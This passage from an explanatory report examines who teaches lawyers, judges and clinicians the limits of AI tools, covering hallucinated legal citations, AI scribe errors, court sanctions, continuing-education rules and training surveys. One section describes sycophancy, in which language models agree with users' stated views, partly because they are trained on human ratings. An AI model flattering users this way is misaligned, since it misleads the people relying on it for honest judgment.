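# Who Teaches Professionals the Limits of AI, and What Incentives Shape the Teaching

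## What does a professional need to know about how AI fails?

Doctors, lawyers, judges, teachers and accountants use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to draft documents, search records and summarise conversations. Most of the newer tools run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge collections of text to produce plausible new text. Their output is often good but sometimes wrong, and the professional who signs it is responsible for the errors. AI literacy is the knowledge and skill needed to use these tools, judge their output and recognise where they fail. Professionals learn it from several kinds of organisation, including the companies that sell the tools.

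In December 2025 Rudy Renfer, an assistant United States attorney in North Carolina with a 30-year career, used an AI tool to draft a brief in a case about military health coverage. He filed it without checking the quotations. The brief cited real decisions of federal appeals courts, but several of the quotations do not appear in those decisions, and one citation is to page 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295. The plaintiff noticed the errors, and in May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), publicly reprimanded Renfer, who had by then lost his job.

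In the medical example, a patient in England was told that they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis, when the test result read "null demyelination". An AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note or letter, had dropped the "null". *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (The Next Web, 2026) cites the case from a warning by England's statutory patient watchdog.

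Both documents read smoothly. Somebody found Renfer's errors by opening the opinions he had cited, and rereading the scribe's text would never have revealed the missing word.

### The main failures

A hallucination is false or invented content that an AI system presents as fact. In *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, Gefen (2026) reported that a patient's medical letter described drug use that never happened. Hallucinations seem more likely where the source material has gaps. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial AI scribes. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe wrote "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and another scribe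 recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. The researchers did not count how often the scribes flagged a gap instead of filling it.

Commentators do not always classify these errors consistently. The Next Web argued that invented facts had misled nobody in the English cases, and that the scribes had only got real sentences slightly wrong. Yet one of its own examples is a hallucination by any ordinary definition, because the note has a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac when that doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it.

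Renfer's brief shows a related failure, in which the tool cites a real source for a claim that does not appear in it. This is harder to catch than an invented source because a lawyer who looks up the case will find that it exists. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a sanctions order from the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) observed that hallucination in court filings now often takes this form. Medical notes can contain a similar error. Two of the three products that Fox and colleagues tested wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, recording the patient's descriptions as if the doctor had observed them.

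An omission is something the document needed that the tool left out. In one test consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and got an answer, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. Omissions are hard for a reviewer to catch because every sentence in the document may be true. The reviewer has to remember what is missing or go back to the recording.

Language models tend to agree with views the user has stated, a failure that researchers call sycophancy. An accountant who types "this expense is deductible, isn't it?" may get a yes even if the model would have answered no to a neutral question. One cause is that developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Asking a chatbot to confirm one's own conclusion is therefore a weak check.

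AI systems perform worse on cases unlike those they learned from. An AI scribe might handle a textbook consultation well but garble the account of a patient with an unfamiliar accent. In Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), patients worried that this would happen to people with regional accents, speech differences or English as a second language. One patient with a communication disability described notes that did not match what they had meant to say. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh (2026) warn that scribes could further disadvantage people whom health services already marginalise. This evidence is testimony and concern so far, and does not show how large the gap is. Still, an average error rate is of little use to a doctor whose patients differ from those in the test.

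The remaining failure is the user's. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgment or other evidence should have overruled it. For example, a GP reads a fluent summary, half remembers the conversation differently, and signs anyway. A false diagnosis that an AI tool produced in 2025 may be another example. Clinicians were supposed to review the tool's output before it entered an NHS record, but Fortune (2025) reported that the practice apparently failed to deal with the errors first. It is unclear whether someone read the text and believed it or nobody read it properly, and the difference matters for training. Renfer, by his own account, never went back to the quotations, so his mistake was failing to check them rather than misjudging them after checking.

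Patients told Healthwatch England of several errors they had spotted after a health professional missed them. The watchdog also acknowledged that nobody yet knows whether AI scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians who write their own notes. Rejecting everything a tool produces would therefore also be a mistake. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct AI advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

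### Three kinds of lesson

A course on AI can teach people how to operate a tool, such as how to start a recording, phrase a request or find the template. It can teach the rules, such as when to ask for a patient's consent or what client information must stay out of a public chatbot. It can also teach people how to recognise errors and what to do about them. Only lessons about errors teach the limits of AI. A lawyer who writes excellent prompts and knows every confidentiality rule may still never think to open the cited opinion and check the quoted page.

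Courses sold as AI literacy may contain any mixture of these. *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers* (Woods, Lyons and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of such courses and found no single agreed framework for what AI literacy includes. Two-thirds of the courses introduced AI, 48% addressed its limitations and risks, 44% its ethical and legal implications, and 33% safe clinical use and critical appraisal. So roughly half of the courses, as their organisers described them, did not cover limits. Also, 44% of the courses lasted less than a week.

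The response to Renfer's brief mixed the kinds of lesson. His office required every attorney to complete two courses that, judging by their titles, covered the rules of professional conduct. Its head also sent staff a memorandum telling them to personally check each quotation in an actual case or other valid source. Of the two, the instruction to check quotations is the one that would have stopped the brief.

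A fuller lesson on errors would match each kind of failure to a check that can find it. Searching for a case by name can show that it was invented, but catching an invented quotation requires reading the cited page. A clinician can check for omissions using a short list of what every note must contain, such as allergies, medicines and the working diagnosis. They can also treat any examination finding in the note of a telephone call as false. Anyone who suspects that a chatbot is just agreeing with them can ask the question again without revealing which answer they prefer.

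Handling an error also includes admitting it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina contrasted Renfer, who disclosed his use of AI only under questioning, with a public defender who reported invented cases in her own filing and received permission to correct it.

### Why the lesson goes stale

Developers replace or adjust the models behind professional tools within months, often under the same product name, and users may have no way to tell. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier for any of the three AI scribes they tested, so they could only record the dates they collected the notes. A doctor who learned in spring that her scribe leaves diagnoses out of her notes cannot easily find out in autumn whether it still does.

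Specific figures, such as error rates, go out of date fastest. In June 2026 UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) stated in the present tense that legal research tools hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, figures from a 2025 article. The North Carolina court had cited the same article a month earlier but described the finding as a year old. An error rate that a professional learned in 2024 may mislead her by late 2026. If the tool has improved, she wastes time on needless checks or refuses sound help. If she has switched products or now gives the tool harder work, the old figure may falsely reassure her.

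Failure rates also depend on how failures are counted. When Fox and colleagues re-reviewed a sample of their notes under different standards, the share with at least one confirmed failure ranged from 28% to 97%. Remembering a failure rate is of little use without knowing the date, product and standard behind it.

The kinds of errors AI makes also change. *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made legal hallucination famous, involved seven nonexistent decisions, and many lawyers learned from it to check whether a case is real. The brief in *Fletcher* contained 16 fabricated quotations, most of them attached to genuine cases, so a lawyer who had learned only the 2023 lesson could have approved it. Fake citations still appear, though. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog described a 2026 case in which two Tennessee attorneys filed more than 24 of them, along with real citations that lacked the quoted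 words or did not support the point.

Research on training lags in the same way. Woods and colleagues searched the literature in August 2024 and published in March 2026, so a reader in late 2026 learns about courses more than two years old. The habit of going back to the source should stay useful longer than any figure, since it does not depend on which model produced the draft.

### Continuing education and the duty of competence

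Most working professionals qualified before these AI tools existed. Any formal training they get on the tools comes largely from continuing education (CE), the courses licensed professionals take after qualifying. Physicians call it continuing medical education (CME), and lawyers call it continuing legal education (CLE).

In the United States, most states require doctors and lawyers to earn a set number of course credits before they can renew their licences. A course typically carries about one credit per hour. California, for instance, requires most lawyers to complete 25 hours every three years. Credits generally count only if they come from a provider accredited to award them or from a course that the licensing authority has approved. Accredited providers include medical schools, hospitals, professional societies and education companies.

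British regulators rely less on counting hours. The solicitors' regulator in England and Wales dropped its fixed annual hours requirement in 2016, and doctors discuss their learning at yearly appraisals that inform the renewal of their licence every five years. Practice in the European Union varies by country and profession.

A continuing education credit usually certifies that a professional attended a course and sometimes that they took a short quiz, so it does not show that they can find a false quotation in a draft. In many places, professionals can meet the entire requirement without spending an hour on AI.

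The Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME), which accredits US providers of physician education, has addressed AI mainly as a tool for making courses. ACCME's *Guidance on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes providers responsible for checking AI-generated teaching material for hallucinations and for having named, qualified people approve it. Where learners use AI during a course, providers should remind them that it can make mistakes and that clinical decisions remain theirs, but the guidance does not set out a curriculum on how AI fails.

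The credits rest on the duty of competence, a professional's obligation to have the knowledge and skill the work requires. Licensing bodies can discipline those who breach it, courts can sanction lawyers, and clients or patients can sue. The duty is older than AI, and using AI does not transfer it to the software. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes a court that held lawyers to their duties of competence and candour (honesty towards the court) whatever tools they use.

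The appeals court in *Fletcher* had earlier considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the result. Many commenters thought existing duties covered the matter, and the court dropped the proposal. In February 2026 it fined the lawyer in *Fletcher* $2,500, and Elrod wrote that ignorance of the risk was no longer an excuse. A duty of this sort sets out what a lawyer must be able to do, but not where she should learn it.

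### Five kinds of teacher

Vendors, the companies that sell or supply AI tools, teach through set-up sessions, help pages and webinars, and sometimes through public argument. In Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026), Tim Cooper, a GP and a clinical director at the scribe company Heidi, argued that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically, not regulation. He is calling for lessons about errors, and also for clinicians to deal with those errors rather than for changes to the product.

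Professional societies, such as bar associations and medical colleges, issue guidance and run courses for their members. Regulators and courts teach through rules and published punishments. According to UNC Law Library, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Employers choose many of the tools and decide what staff must learn before using them, but Renfer's office issued its memorandum only after the court demanded an explanation. CE providers sell or give away the courses that carry credit.

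These roles overlap. A hospital can be both an employer and an accredited provider, and a society may take a vendor's money for a course it runs. Some of the clearest information about how AI fails comes from outside all five groups. Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of AI scribes that the provincial government had recommended to doctors. The auditor general found that the scribes regularly produced incorrect, incomplete and hallucinated information, Ars Technica reported in *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026).

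## How do lawyers and judges learn where AI fails?

American lawyers can learn about AI errors from ethics guidance, continuing education courses, statutes, court orders and the news. Only a handful of states require them to study technology, and even in those states a lawyer can often choose a course that doesn't cover AI.

### Guidance from the bar

The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary membership body whose model ethics rules most states have adapted into their own. In July 2024, its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, the best-known US guidance on lawyers' use of generative AI. The committee wrote that lawyers need not become experts but do need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool they use can and cannot do. It suggested reading about AI tools aimed at the legal profession, attending continuing legal education programmes and consulting people who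 know the technology. It also said that how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task, and that managers should set clear policies and see that their staff get training.

ABA Opinion 512 is advisory. State authorities, not the ABA, discipline lawyers, so a lawyer does not break a rule merely by not reading the opinion. The opinion also leaves the teaching to others. It advises lawyers to read about legal AI tools, but what they read may well come from the companies that sell those tools.

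In August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, to consider moving its 2023 guidance on AI into the official comments on the rules of conduct. The court wanted lawyers across the state to be familiar with the guidance, which suggests it doubted that publishing it had been enough.

The State Bar's ethics committee approved draft changes to those comments for public consultation on 13 March 2026, and on 19 March it emailed every licensed lawyer. The email, the State Bar of California's *COPRAC Advisory Regarding Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hallucinations* (2026), warns of invented content, outdated or incomplete legal authorities, and confidential information leaked through prompts. Lawyers who did not know that AI hallucinates are still responsible for what they file, and those who manage others must provide reasonable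 policies, training and oversight. The one-page email probably reached more California lawyers than any course has.

In May, *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) presented new guidance that splits competence into two duties. Before using a tool on a client's matter, a lawyer must understand its capabilities, data sources and limitations, including its common failure modes. Afterwards, the lawyer must review, verify and correct the output. Because updates change these systems, lawyers must also reassess them periodically. That is a sensible way to deal with stale lessons, although a lawyer in a two-person firm may not know how to carry it out. The document also notes that generative AI sounds confident, which encourages people to trust it.

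Much of the new material concerns agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with little or no human prompting. Such a system might prepare responses to the other side's document requests or handle intake for new clients. An error at an early step can carry through to later ones before a lawyer reviews the work. The State Bar holds that lawyers should oversee a system more closely when it has more autonomy.

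The rule amendments have moved more slowly. The first draft, *Proposed Amended Rules AI clean redline* (2026), would have added a comment that a lawyer must "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" on any AI output used in representing a client. The version revised after public comments, set out in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), requires lawyers to exercise professional judgment over every aspect of their use of AI, but its explicit duty to verify covers only the legal authorities they cite. An AI summary of what a witness said would fall under the vaguer duty to exercise judgment. The second round of public comment closed on 6 August 2026. The amendments need the California Supreme Court's approval and would alter only the comments that explain the rules.

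### Required courses

A course requirement should reach every lawyer, including those who don't read guidance, but New Jersey's requirement shows that making lawyers attend a course can guarantee little about what they learn.

Lawyers in New Jersey must complete 24 hours of continuing education every two years. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Amendments to the Regulations of the Board on Continuing Legal Education* (2026) now require at least one of those hours to be in "technology-related subjects". Lawyers whose two-year cycle ends on 31 December 2027 will be the first to report on it. Those whose cycle ends in December 2026 are exempt until their next one, which runs to the end of 2028. Lawyers certify their own compliance.

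The definition of technology-related subjects begins with developments in AI, including generative AI. It then lists the operation of legal software, electronic evidence, cybersecurity, privacy, data breaches, electronic research and brief-writing, and internal policies, including the oversight of outside vendors. The definition introduces these subjects with the word "include", so they are examples of what counts, and a course need not cover more than one. An hour on how a firm should respond to a stolen laptop would satisfy the rule without mentioning AI. An hour on drafting briefs faster with an AI tool would probably satisfy it too, since the definition does not mention false output or how to check for it.

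New Jersey's court said its definition aligns in substance with New York's. New York's requirement began in 2023 as one credit every two years in cybersecurity, privacy and data protection, and was not originally tied to AI. Esquire Solutions' *New Jersey High Court Calls for CLE on Artificial Intelligence* lists California, Florida, North Carolina and the US Virgin Islands as the other jurisdictions with technology education mandates.

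A course with AI in its title may still have little to do with catching errors. *New York State Bar Association Launches Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Continuing Legal Education* (Alexander, 2026) describes a nine-part lunchtime series that ran from February to June 2026. Judging by their titles, six of the sessions treated AI as a subject of legal work, covering regulation in New York, regulation abroad, lawsuits over AI, the disclosure of AI evidence, its admissibility, and its use in criminal cases. These topics are useful to lawyers, but they are separate from how to check whether a quotation in a brief is real. The remaining three covered the ethics of lawyers' own AI use, what attorneys need to know about AI, and how to evaluate any new technology. The speakers at the session on what attorneys need to know were an executive at Google Cloud, the chief executive of RegLabs AI,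 and a legal and compliance officer at the investment firm Two Sigma.

In California, the regulator writes the lesson itself. The State Bar of California's *Ethics & Technology Resources* describes a one-hour course, produced by the Bar's Office of Professional Competence, that any organisation can teach to its members. It comes with a lesson plan, slides, polling questions and handouts, and counts as technology credit. The course introduces generative AI, its benefits in legal work, and ethical issues such as confidentiality, bias and accountability. The State Bar strongly encourages lawyers to prioritise education about AI, but does not require them to take this or any other course on the subject.

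Other providers teach lawyers to build AI tools. Hill (2026) reported in November, in *University of California law school offers intensive course on AI*, that the University of California's law school in San Francisco is launching a three-day course on building such tools for legal work.

### A proposal for law schools

California has also considered starting earlier, in law school. In March 2026 the State Bar's Committee of Bar Examiners discussed whether the practical training that some law students must complete, worth six credits, should also cover what AI and other technology can do, their "limitations" and how to use them competently, according to The Law Reporters' *California State Weighs Rule to Make AI Training Mandatory in Law Schools* (2026). Staff also recommended adding AI to the compulsory course on professional responsibility.

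This proposal is more demanding than New Jersey's definition, at least on paper, because it includes the word "limitations." But it would apply only to the 25 California law schools that have state accreditation alone or none, not to the 17 that the ABA accredits. The ABA had no comparable proposal pending.

The State Bar polled the deans of the 25 schools. Of those who answered, 89% agreed that law students should be trained in AI, but only 45% thought the State Bar should require courses on its competent use. More than half (56%) said their existing curriculum already prepared students adequately. The gap between the first two figures is not very surprising, since deans who want AI taught have an obvious reason to prefer deciding how. The 56% figure is harder to interpret, because the deans were grading their own schools and nobody had tested the students.

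The committee had adopted nothing as of the March discussion. It could formally take up the proposal from April 2026, but it is unclear whether it has adopted anything since.

### California's new statute

California's governor signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026, making the state one of the first to regulate lawyers' use of generative AI by statute, as the law firm Holland & Knight noted (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*).

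GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) gives the enacted text, which forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI or to enter confidential information into systems that do not restrict access to it. Lawyers must take reasonable steps to verify the accuracy of AI output, including every citation to a case or statute, and to correct any errors in material they use. They must tell the court if they used generative AI in any document they submit. A separate provision bars court papers from containing any citation that a responsible lawyer has not personally verified, whether or not AI supplied it. Courts can punish breaches of that provision under their existing power to sanction improper filings.

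The act does not require lawyers to take any training. The words "education or training" appear only once, in a part about firms that arbitrate or mediate disputes. The State Bar may consider additional education when it awards those firms higher tiers of a voluntary certificate.

Legislators also changed what lawyers must do to check a citation. The June version of the bill would have barred citations that the lawyer had not "personally read and verified", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), an analysis for legislators. The enacted version drops "read". A lawyer who confirms only that a case exists might therefore think she has verified the citation, and miss a false quotation like those in Renfer's brief. Her check ought not to satisfy the act's separate duty to check accuracy, but she would need to know that a real case can be falsely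 quoted to see why.

On the other hand, a rule can prompt people to learn without formal training. Anyone who signs court papers in California now has a reason to learn what verification involves, and judges can use the required disclosures of AI use to decide where to look for errors. It is too early to know whether the act will reduce errors.

### Courses as punishment

Some lawyers take a course on AI because a judge orders it. In *Pauliah v. University of Mississippi Medical Center*, decided in December 2025, a lawyer filed a client's sworn declaration that quoted testimony no witness had given. The client seems to have taken the lead in producing the declaration, but the lawyer had questioned those witnesses himself and had the transcripts. Judge Carlton Reeves wrote that simply checking them would have exposed the fake quotations. Esquire Solutions reported that Reeves ordered the lawyer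 to pay $4,000 to opposing counsel and attend a continuing legal education course on AI-generated citations.

Mississippi's continuing education rules have no technology requirement, so the sanction filled a gap for this one lawyer. It is less clear how well it fits his mistake, because he needed no special knowledge of language models to compare a quotation with a transcript in his own files. A course could help if it persuaded him to make that comparison routinely, but might not if it only explained why chatbots invent things.

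Judges can order training, among other remedies. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case over invented decisions, the judge declined to order more training because the law firm had already arranged some. He imposed a $5,000 penalty and had the lawyers write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and required their firm to make certifications for two years. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reviewed that case and several others and found that the penalty often depended partly on how candid lawyers were after the errors were discovered. Lawyers who follow these reports therefore learn about admitting errors as well as checking for them.

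Sanctions teach very late. They reach a lawyer only after a false statement has reached a court and someone has noticed it.

### The English High Court on guidance

English judges have addressed whether publishing guidance is enough. In June 2025 the High Court decided *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a trainee barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a claim about housing for a homeless man. She denied using AI to write the document, but the court did not accept her explanation. In the second case, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities in the papers did not exist.

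Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the judgment, reviewed the existing guidance from regulators, professional bodies and the judiciary. It described the danger accurately, but lawyers had still cited fake cases. She concluded that guidance alone was insufficient, and that heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators had to take practical and effective measures to make sure lawyers followed it. She warned that in future cases the court would ask whether those leaders had done so. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators and raised questions about how the trainee's supervisors had allocated her work.

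The judgment shifted some responsibility for teaching to employers and supervisors. It did not require a course, specify what one should cover, or make anyone test whether lawyers could recognise a false citation.

Barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached its hundredth suspected or confirmed case in October 2026. A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported at least 25 cases in England and Wales during 2026 that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). They included a dispute between tax lawyers and a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, in which a barrister built an argument on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

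Not all of the 25 cases involve lawyers who missed an error. In one criminal case, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep. The problem continued after *Ayinde*, but we can't tell from these cases whether it would have been worse without the judgment.

### Training for judges

Judges encounter AI errors in court filings and, increasingly, in work from their own chambers. In October 2025, two federal judges told the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee that their staff had used AI tools to prepare orders containing errors, which the judges had withdrawn. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing an AI clerk for judges, supplied by a company called Learned Hand, and at least nine other states have their own pilots.

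The main free course for state courts is AI Literacy for Courts. It comes from a consortium of the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that supports state judiciaries, and the Thomson Reuters Institute. NCSC's *Building AI literacy with role-based learning* credits the consortium's workforce readiness workgroup as its author. The course has more than 20 videos, webinars and documents. Eight are for everybody and the rest are for particular roles, with separate pathways for judges, administrators, staff attorneys, court reporters, clerks and interpreters. Teaching the whole courthouse makes sense because staff can introduce an error into a document that a judge then signs.

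The Thomson Reuters Institute belongs to Thomson Reuters, which has a stake in what judges believe about AI errors because it sells the legal research service Westlaw and the AI assistant CoCounsel. Both products have figured in court decisions about false citations. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, and the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee warned that AI tools from well-regarded legal technology companies still carry the risk, according to Vaquill. Researchers have also tested legal research tools, including Westlaw's, and found that they hallucinate.

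Thomson Reuters' involvement does not necessarily make the course biased, since NCSC co-wrote it and a legal publisher knows a great deal about how courts work. But neither NCSC's page nor the State Justice Institute's announcement, *AI Literacy Curriculum Assists Judges, Court Personnel in Implementing AI Responsibly*, states who paid for the course. Judges taking it cannot tell from those pages how much Thomson Reuters paid, or whether its staff could approve or remove material.

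Both descriptions cover errors only briefly. NCSC lists guidance on "hallucinations" and deepfakes under emerging challenges. The State Justice Institute describes this part as advanced guidance and refers to "preventing" hallucinations, which is an odd aim for judges, who can check a tool's output but can do little to stop it from making things up. Both outlines mostly cover ethics, human oversight and practical uses such as translation, chatbots and legal research. Neither mentions omissions or false quotations from real cases, or describes an exercise in which a judge has to find an error in a draft, though some of the 20-odd resources may well cover these things. The course includes knowledge-check questions, but answering a question about hallucinations correctly doesn't show that a judge would notice one in a draft.

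California's existing standard for judges also focuses on conduct. It advises judicial officers who use generative AI to take reasonable steps to verify the material and correct errors, including in material others prepared for them. SB 574 requires the state's Judicial Council to review that standard and revise it as necessary. An earlier version of the bill would have required judges to disclose when they or their staff had relied on AI for a ruling, but legislators removed that requirement.

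### The record of caught errors

Most of what we know about lawyers' AI errors comes from court decisions. *AI Hallucination Cases* is the most widely used collection, kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist whose figures judges cite. He includes decisions that discuss the use of AI in more than a passing remark and find or imply that a party relied on hallucinated content. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgment call.

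Charlotin's page listed 1,455 decisions worldwide on 17 May 2026. Vaquill found 2,184 there in October, including 1,492 from the United States. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) estimated the number at 712 in December 2025.

| When | Decisions listed worldwide | Count given by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
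| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| July 2026 | 1,641 | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |

In Vaquill's count of the US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of those 587 entries carried a professional sanction, and an entry can record only a warning, so the total is not the number of lawyers whom courts have punished, though it is often misread that way. People who represent themselves don't get emails from a bar association or have to complete continuing education, so nothing described above is aimed at them, even though they are the largest group in the data.

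US entries for lawyers alone numbered 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Most of that growth came after Opinion 512. Over the same period, many more lawyers started using AI, and judges and opponents learned to look for fake citations, so the growth doesn't show that the opinion failed.

Charlotin, whose database is the best public record of these failures, also has a product to sell. He has used the database to develop an automated reference checker meant to catch them, and he offers demonstrations of it. This is no reason to doubt the entries, which anyone can compare with the underlying orders.

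### Who gets caught

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, used Charlotin's data in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* to find out which lawyers were involved. She downloaded the US entries on 9 October 2025 and removed cases where people represented themselves, which left 114 cases dating from June 2023. She then read the orders to identify the lawyers and looked up the size of their firms, sometimes guessing whether a lawyer practised alone.

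The cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices and another 39.5% had two to 25 lawyers, so about 90% were solo or small. Two had more than a thousand lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%.

Only 34 of the 114 cases named the AI tool. ChatGPT was named in 18 of those, Westlaw's AI tools in six, Anthropic's Claude in five and LexisNexis's tools in three, and some cases involved more than one. Vaquill's later, larger count was similar. Of 117 entries that named a tool, about 57 mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. A course that warned lawyers only about public chatbots would leave out a good part of the problem.

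Pfefferkorn attributes the pattern to pressure. Lawyers in small practices have heavy caseloads, little support, and the same illnesses and family duties as everyone else, so the prospect of saving time with AI is attractive. Her explanation is plausible, and it matters for training because an overworked lawyer who knows that AI invents cases may still skip the check. She also found many cases in which the lawyer had not understood that the tools could be wrong. A course could plausibly help those lawyers, but the ones who already know the risk may need more time or a colleague to check the brief.

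Five lawyers appeared in more than one of her cases, and judges called out one of them in four cases within 30 days. Ignorance is a poor explanation for these lawyers' later filings, unless they had already submitted them when the first error came to light.

Pfefferkorn argues for compulsory courses on AI research tools, among other measures, but expects that some lawyers would take them and still file fake citations.

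### What the counts cannot show

These figures can't be turned into error rates because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI in total. Small firms account for 90% of Pfefferkorn's sample, but she also says small and solo practices dominate the US profession, so their share of the errors may be only a little above their share of the work. ChatGPT may likewise appear most often because more lawyers use it, and a less popular tool could appear in fewer cases despite a higher error rate.

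The data also cover only errors that someone caught and a court then discussed. Invented cases are probably overrepresented because they are the easiest errors to expose, while both the opponent and the judge may miss misdescribed cases and omitted authorities. Large firms may make fewer mistakes, or their staff may find them before filing. Even when an opponent notices an error, the parties may settle or quietly correct the document, and no judge writes about it.

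Court orders rarely record what training the lawyer had, and this is the most serious gap in the evidence on who teaches lawyers. A lawyer in the database may have had no training on AI, watched a vendor's introductory webinar, or taken a good one-hour class on checking citations the month before. To find out whether any of this training helped, researchers would have to compare lawyers who had taken a course with similar lawyers who had not, and count both groups' sound filings as well as their bad ones.

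## How do clinicians learn where AI fails?

Several large surveys have asked doctors and nurses about their AI training, but none tested whether they could catch an AI error. The evidence on lawyers has the opposite gap.

### Use and training

Five recent surveys covered both clinicians' use of AI and their training in it. The American Medical Association (AMA), a national doctors' society, surveyed US physicians for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) surveyed UK GPs through Doctors.net.uk, a professional network. Incredible Health, a company that matches nurses with employers, surveyed American nurses for its *Annual State of Nursing Report* (2026). *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support* (Carter, 2026), a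 university study, also surveyed American nurses, recruiting them through a commercial online panel. Elsevier, a publisher that sells clinical decision tools, surveyed doctors and nurses in 118 countries and announced the results in *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Used AI at work | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | 1,692 US physicians, early 2026 | 72% | 27% had none from any source |
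| Blease and colleagues | 1,005 UK GPs, January 2025 | 25% | 95% had none from their employer in the past year |
| Incredible Health | 2,240 US nurses, 2026 | 44% | 46% had none in the past year |
| Carter | 1,136 US nurses, mid-2026 | 65% | 50% had no formal training |
| *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier* | 2,757 clinicians worldwide, 2025–26 | 49% | 68% reported insufficient training |

The figures for AI use are not directly comparable, because the AMA asked about 17 kinds of AI task while Blease and Carter asked only about generative AI. The figures may also be too high if people interested in AI were more likely to respond. The AMA, Incredible Health and Elsevier's announcement give no response rate, and the other two surveys relied on volunteers from online panels.

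The UK has a better sample. The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses the country's doctors, received responses from 51,727 trainee doctors for *The national training survey 2026*, a response rate of 68%. The survey's UK-wide summary covers teaching, workload, burnout and discrimination, but not AI training.

The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, also overstated the AMA's result. It put the share of physicians using AI at 81%, which includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

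Most American doctors have had some training, usually from an employer, but not much. In an AMA survey, only 11% of those with any training said they had received "a lot" from any source, or about 8% of all respondents. 92% of respondents wanted more.

Only 14% of physicians wanted to be taught by AI companies, the least popular of nine options, even though they could choose as many as they wished. The most popular, at 49%, was training on their electronic health record system. But the companies that sell record systems also sell AI. Carter cites an analysis which found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive AI models in 2023, and that 79% of those hospitals relied on models from the developer of their record system. A doctor who would rather not learn from an AI company could therefore end up doing so if her hospital leaves the training to its supplier.

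### Who misses out on employers' training

The 95% figure for British GPs comes from a question that asked only about training from an employer, though the paper's abstract says these doctors had no professional training in using generative AI. About 44% of the respondents were partners, who generally own their practices and so may have no employer to train them. Another 15% were locums, who fill in temporarily. Some of the 95% may have taken a course elsewhere, but the figure still suggests that very few practices were running one.

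A year later, the same survey found that AI use had doubled to 52% (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026, *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*). The paper gave no new figure for training. Among GPs who used AI, 47% of locums used it to suggest possible diagnoses, compared with 21% of partners. That group included only 66 locums, so the exact gap is uncertain. The pattern is still worrying, because locums seem to be using AI for some of the riskiest work and, since they move between practices, are probably the doctors most likely to miss a practice's training session.

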